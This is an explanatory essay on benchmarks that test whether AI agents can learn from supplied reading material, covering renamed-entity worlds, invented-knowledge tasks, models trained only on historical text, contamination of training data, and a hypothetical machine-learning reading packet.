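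Comparing an agent's results with and without a text can show that the text helped, but not which part of it helped. An agent given a research paper might copy the sample code and ignore three pages on when the method fails. To find out which part helped, a designer would have to remove the code and the explanation separately.

The benchmark is also getting older. *SIEVE* (2026), a study of how models can learn from written material, still used it but printed no sample questions, to avoid leaking them.

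### The same facts under different names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured how much familiarity helps a model that has documents to read. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents. One set uses real names, and the other replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between documents are otherwise the same.

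Models answered 1,200 questions in each world, each requiring facts from two or more documents. One asks who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as

KA = score with real names − score with invented names

where the score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. With no documents, models scored about 20 in the real world and close to 0 in the invented one, so the knowledge advantage was about 20 points. The table shows how it changed when the models got documents.

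| Access to documents | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One search before answering | 4.0 points wider | 1.3 points wider |
| Alternating searches and reasoning | 5.2 points narrower | 10.3 points narrower |
| Ten documents supplied, including all the necessary ones | No advantage, or a reversed one | No advantage, or a reversed one |

A single search raised scores in both worlds but helped more with familiar names. The retrieval system, which relied on a language model, found the right documents less often in the invented world. Once the models had all the information they needed, familiarity stopped helping and sometimes lowered scores, perhaps because remembered facts interfered with those in the documents.

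Prior knowledge therefore helped mainly with finding the documents. If the same is true of research tasks, a test that supplies the papers should depend less on what each model remembers than a test that lets the model search for them.

A second task, in which models had to get from one page to another by following links, complicates this. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher in the real world. Letting it read the pages narrowed the gap by only 9.3 points. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess which link leads towards Brussels, whatever the current page contains. Research is more like this task than like answering questions from ten documents, because a researcher has to guess which direction is promising.

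Renaming removes facts about particular people and places but leaves general knowledge, such as arithmetic and physical laws, intact. Much of what a machine learning researcher knows is also general. Gu and colleagues suggest renaming software libraries and functions for programming tasks, but a model might still recognise an optimizer from its update rule.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this problem. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted an existing one, in three episodes from the history of science and two made-up cases. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% after renaming, where chance was 50%. But it still got relativity right every time after renaming, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory.

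Renaming can also remove useful information. Accuracy on the two made-up cases fell from 83% to 25%, although the model had no famous episode to remember, apparently because the ordinary meaning of the names had helped it follow the argument. A drop after renaming is therefore an unreliable measure of recall unless, as in *SynthWorlds*, the new names carry the same kind of meaning as the old ones.

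### Invented laws and altered manuals

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of reading material containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have. Some experts invented everything, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, or used obscure and very recent documents. Each set came with several tasks, 1,899 in all, and took about 20 hours to prepare.

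In one example, the model reads the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to use a function that doesn't exist to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the function wasn't in the manual and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires, along with the drone's number and destination.

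The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the reading material, the success rate was below 1%, so the tasks depend on it. All ten models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The strict scoring makes the models look worse at reading than they were. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model that misses one fails the task. If a model met each requirement independently with probability p, solving 23.7% of tasks would need p^16.6 = 0.237, so p would be about 0.92. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model could learn most of a document and still get a low score. The strict scoring also helps explain why the score without the documents is so close to zero.

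Unstated requirements don't seem to be the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the reading material, and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive from them. (The rest were too short to classify.)

GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of the tasks it failed and misused it in 62%, and many failures showed both faults. The better of the ten models ignored relevant material less often, but the misuse rate was at least 60% for all ten. Noticing the right passage was apparently easier for the models than applying it correctly.

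Models did worst in the category closest to research, where they had to work out a rule from data or reason within a simulated environment. They solved about 11% of these tasks, roughly 6 percentage points less than when the documents stated the rules. A supplied text can test either the skill of reading a method or the separate skill of discovering one from evidence.

Models do somewhat better when the reading material is prepared for them. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a system that extracts written skills from the material, then gives them to the model along with the task. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. As in the PACE experiment, the workflow around the model affects how well it uses a text.

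### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model only on text written up to a chosen date and ask it to make discoveries that came later, instead of finding a text newer than the model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such text could learn to write Python, which was invented decades later, from a few example functions. Given 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the modern web, though they improved with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model saw a function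 that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This is a completed experiment on learning from supplied text, and a particularly clean one, because remembered code could not have helped. It is still a long way from research. Models trained on old text are generally weak, partly because there is little of it and scanning introduces errors. On an easy set of school science questions, Levine and colleagues' model got 56% right, compared with 77% for a much smaller modern model. If a model trained on old text fails to discover relativity, that is probably because it isn't very capable.

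GPT-1900, a smaller model, comes closer to addressing Hassabis's question. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a physics score of 0.58 for an intermediate version. But somebody who knew the later physics chose the observations, and knowing which anomalies matter is a large part of the discovery.

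The training data may not have been entirely from before 1900 either. The card describes the base model's 22 billion tokens as pre-1900 text, but according to the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model includes some later data.

Later text is hard to keep out. Levine and colleagues' model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite its 1930 cutoff. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, catalogues contain wrong dates, and modern scanning software sometimes inserts modern facts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced one of their model's leaks to the dating of journals. The catalogue could list a long-running series under the year it began, so volumes from decades later got through and the 1913 model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

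Training a model to hold a conversation can also contaminate it, because developers normally use a modern model to write or grade the answers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues avoided much of this contamination by allowing only answers built from the words of historical documents.

They also tested several of these models on 1,744 historical events. By the more lenient of two standards, their own model recognised at most 0.6% of events after its cutoff and about 20% of events before it. Since it missed most of the earlier events, it could have missed leaked ones too. If it recognises both at the same rate, about 3% of later events (0.6 / 20.3) had leaked. The same calculation gives just under 2% for Levine and colleagues' model, which recognised a larger share of earlier events. A single leak could spoil a test of whether the model can make a particular discovery.

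For machine learning, the useful cutoffs are much more recent. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on old Polish text, mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers wanted to test financial forecasts without hindsight, but a researcher could also ask the 2016 model to improve on the neural networks of its day and see whether it proposes the transformer, published in 2017. It probably wouldn't succeed for now, since the largest models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters, according to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues.

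Ordinary models can rediscover findings published shortly after their own cutoffs. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) reports that a system built on a language model largely recovered the main ideas of many of the 51 chemistry papers it was tested on, all newer than the model's training data. The system started from each paper's research background, which chemistry students had extracted from the finished paper. As with GPT-1900's anomalies, the choice of starting point may have supplied part of the answer.

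*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) instead proposes making a capable modern model forget one result, along with everything that would reveal it, and then asking the model to derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden software tests would verify the answer. This would avoid the weakness of small historical models, but it would require proof that the model had forgotten the result, which is at least as hard as showing that a training set contains no later text.

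### A reading packet for machine learning

A designer could apply these lessons to a machine learning task with a packet of eight documents. In this hypothetical example, the agent has to train a program that sorts customer messages by topic. A fifth of the training labels are wrong, and the score is accuracy on a hidden test set with correct labels. The packet contains:

- An unpublished four-page note on a method for training with wrong labels. It gives less weight to examples on which the network keeps changing its mind. The note's authors tested it only on images. Copied with their settings, it gives 72% accuracy on the messages, and with suitable settings it gives 82%.
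- Six accurate papers on other subjects, such as compressing networks and loading data faster.
- A report that discarding the examples with the highest loss raised accuracy by 6 points. The experiment took place as described, but its validation labels had the same errors as its training labels. On correct labels, the method makes accuracy worse. The report explains where the labels came from, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

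The simplest comparison is between the full packet and no packet. Two more arms make the result much easier to interpret.

| What the agent can read | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 74% |
| The note alone | 81% | 79% |
| Everything except the note | 64% | 74% |
| The full packet | 73% | 79% |

C gains more from the note than D does, 11 points against 5, but it is worse at choosing which document to rely on. When both documents are present, the misleading report apparently lowers C's score by 8 points, while D ignores the report or tests it and drops it. With only the first and last rows, D would look like the slightly better reader, because it gains 5 points from the packet and C gains 3.

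D started 4 points higher, possibly because it had already learned a similar technique, so its smaller gain from the note doesn't necessarily mean that it understood the note less well. The arm with no packet measures this initial advantage but doesn't remove it.

Copying the note unchanged scores 72%, which is the baseline. Both agents scored well above it when they had the note alone, so both adapted the method. With the full packet, C scored barely above it. The designer would need several runs in every arm before relying on differences of this size, and would need to check the logs to confirm why C did worse.

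The note is the hardest part of the packet to produce. Dou and colleagues' experts could invent a legal system because a fictional country's law is whatever they write. But a training method has to work when the agent runs it, so someone has to discover one and keep it private. The method is usable only until someone publishes it or a similar one.

Inventing the dataset takes less work. The designer could corrupt the labels according to an arbitrary rule, such as reversing two topics in messages from three particular offices, and describe the rule only in the note. The rule would be new to every model and true in the experiment. But an agent that used it would show that it could read a data description, which is easier than adapting a method.

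A packet like this measures whether an agent can understand a new method, choose it over worse advice and adapt it to a different problem. It doesn't test whether the agent could have found the note, because somebody has already reduced the literature to eight documents, and the agent can reasonably assume that at least one of them matters. Agents did poorly at searching for sources in *TaxoBench*, and *Into the Unknown* allowed searching in addition to the papers it supplied.

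One planted bad result also tests only a small part of the judgment that researchers build up over years. An experienced researcher may know that certain kinds of gains usually vanish in larger models, or that a popular dataset has unreliable labels, and may distrust a report for reasons that appear nowhere in it. The packet can test only whether the agent doubts results that the packet's documents give it reason to doubt.
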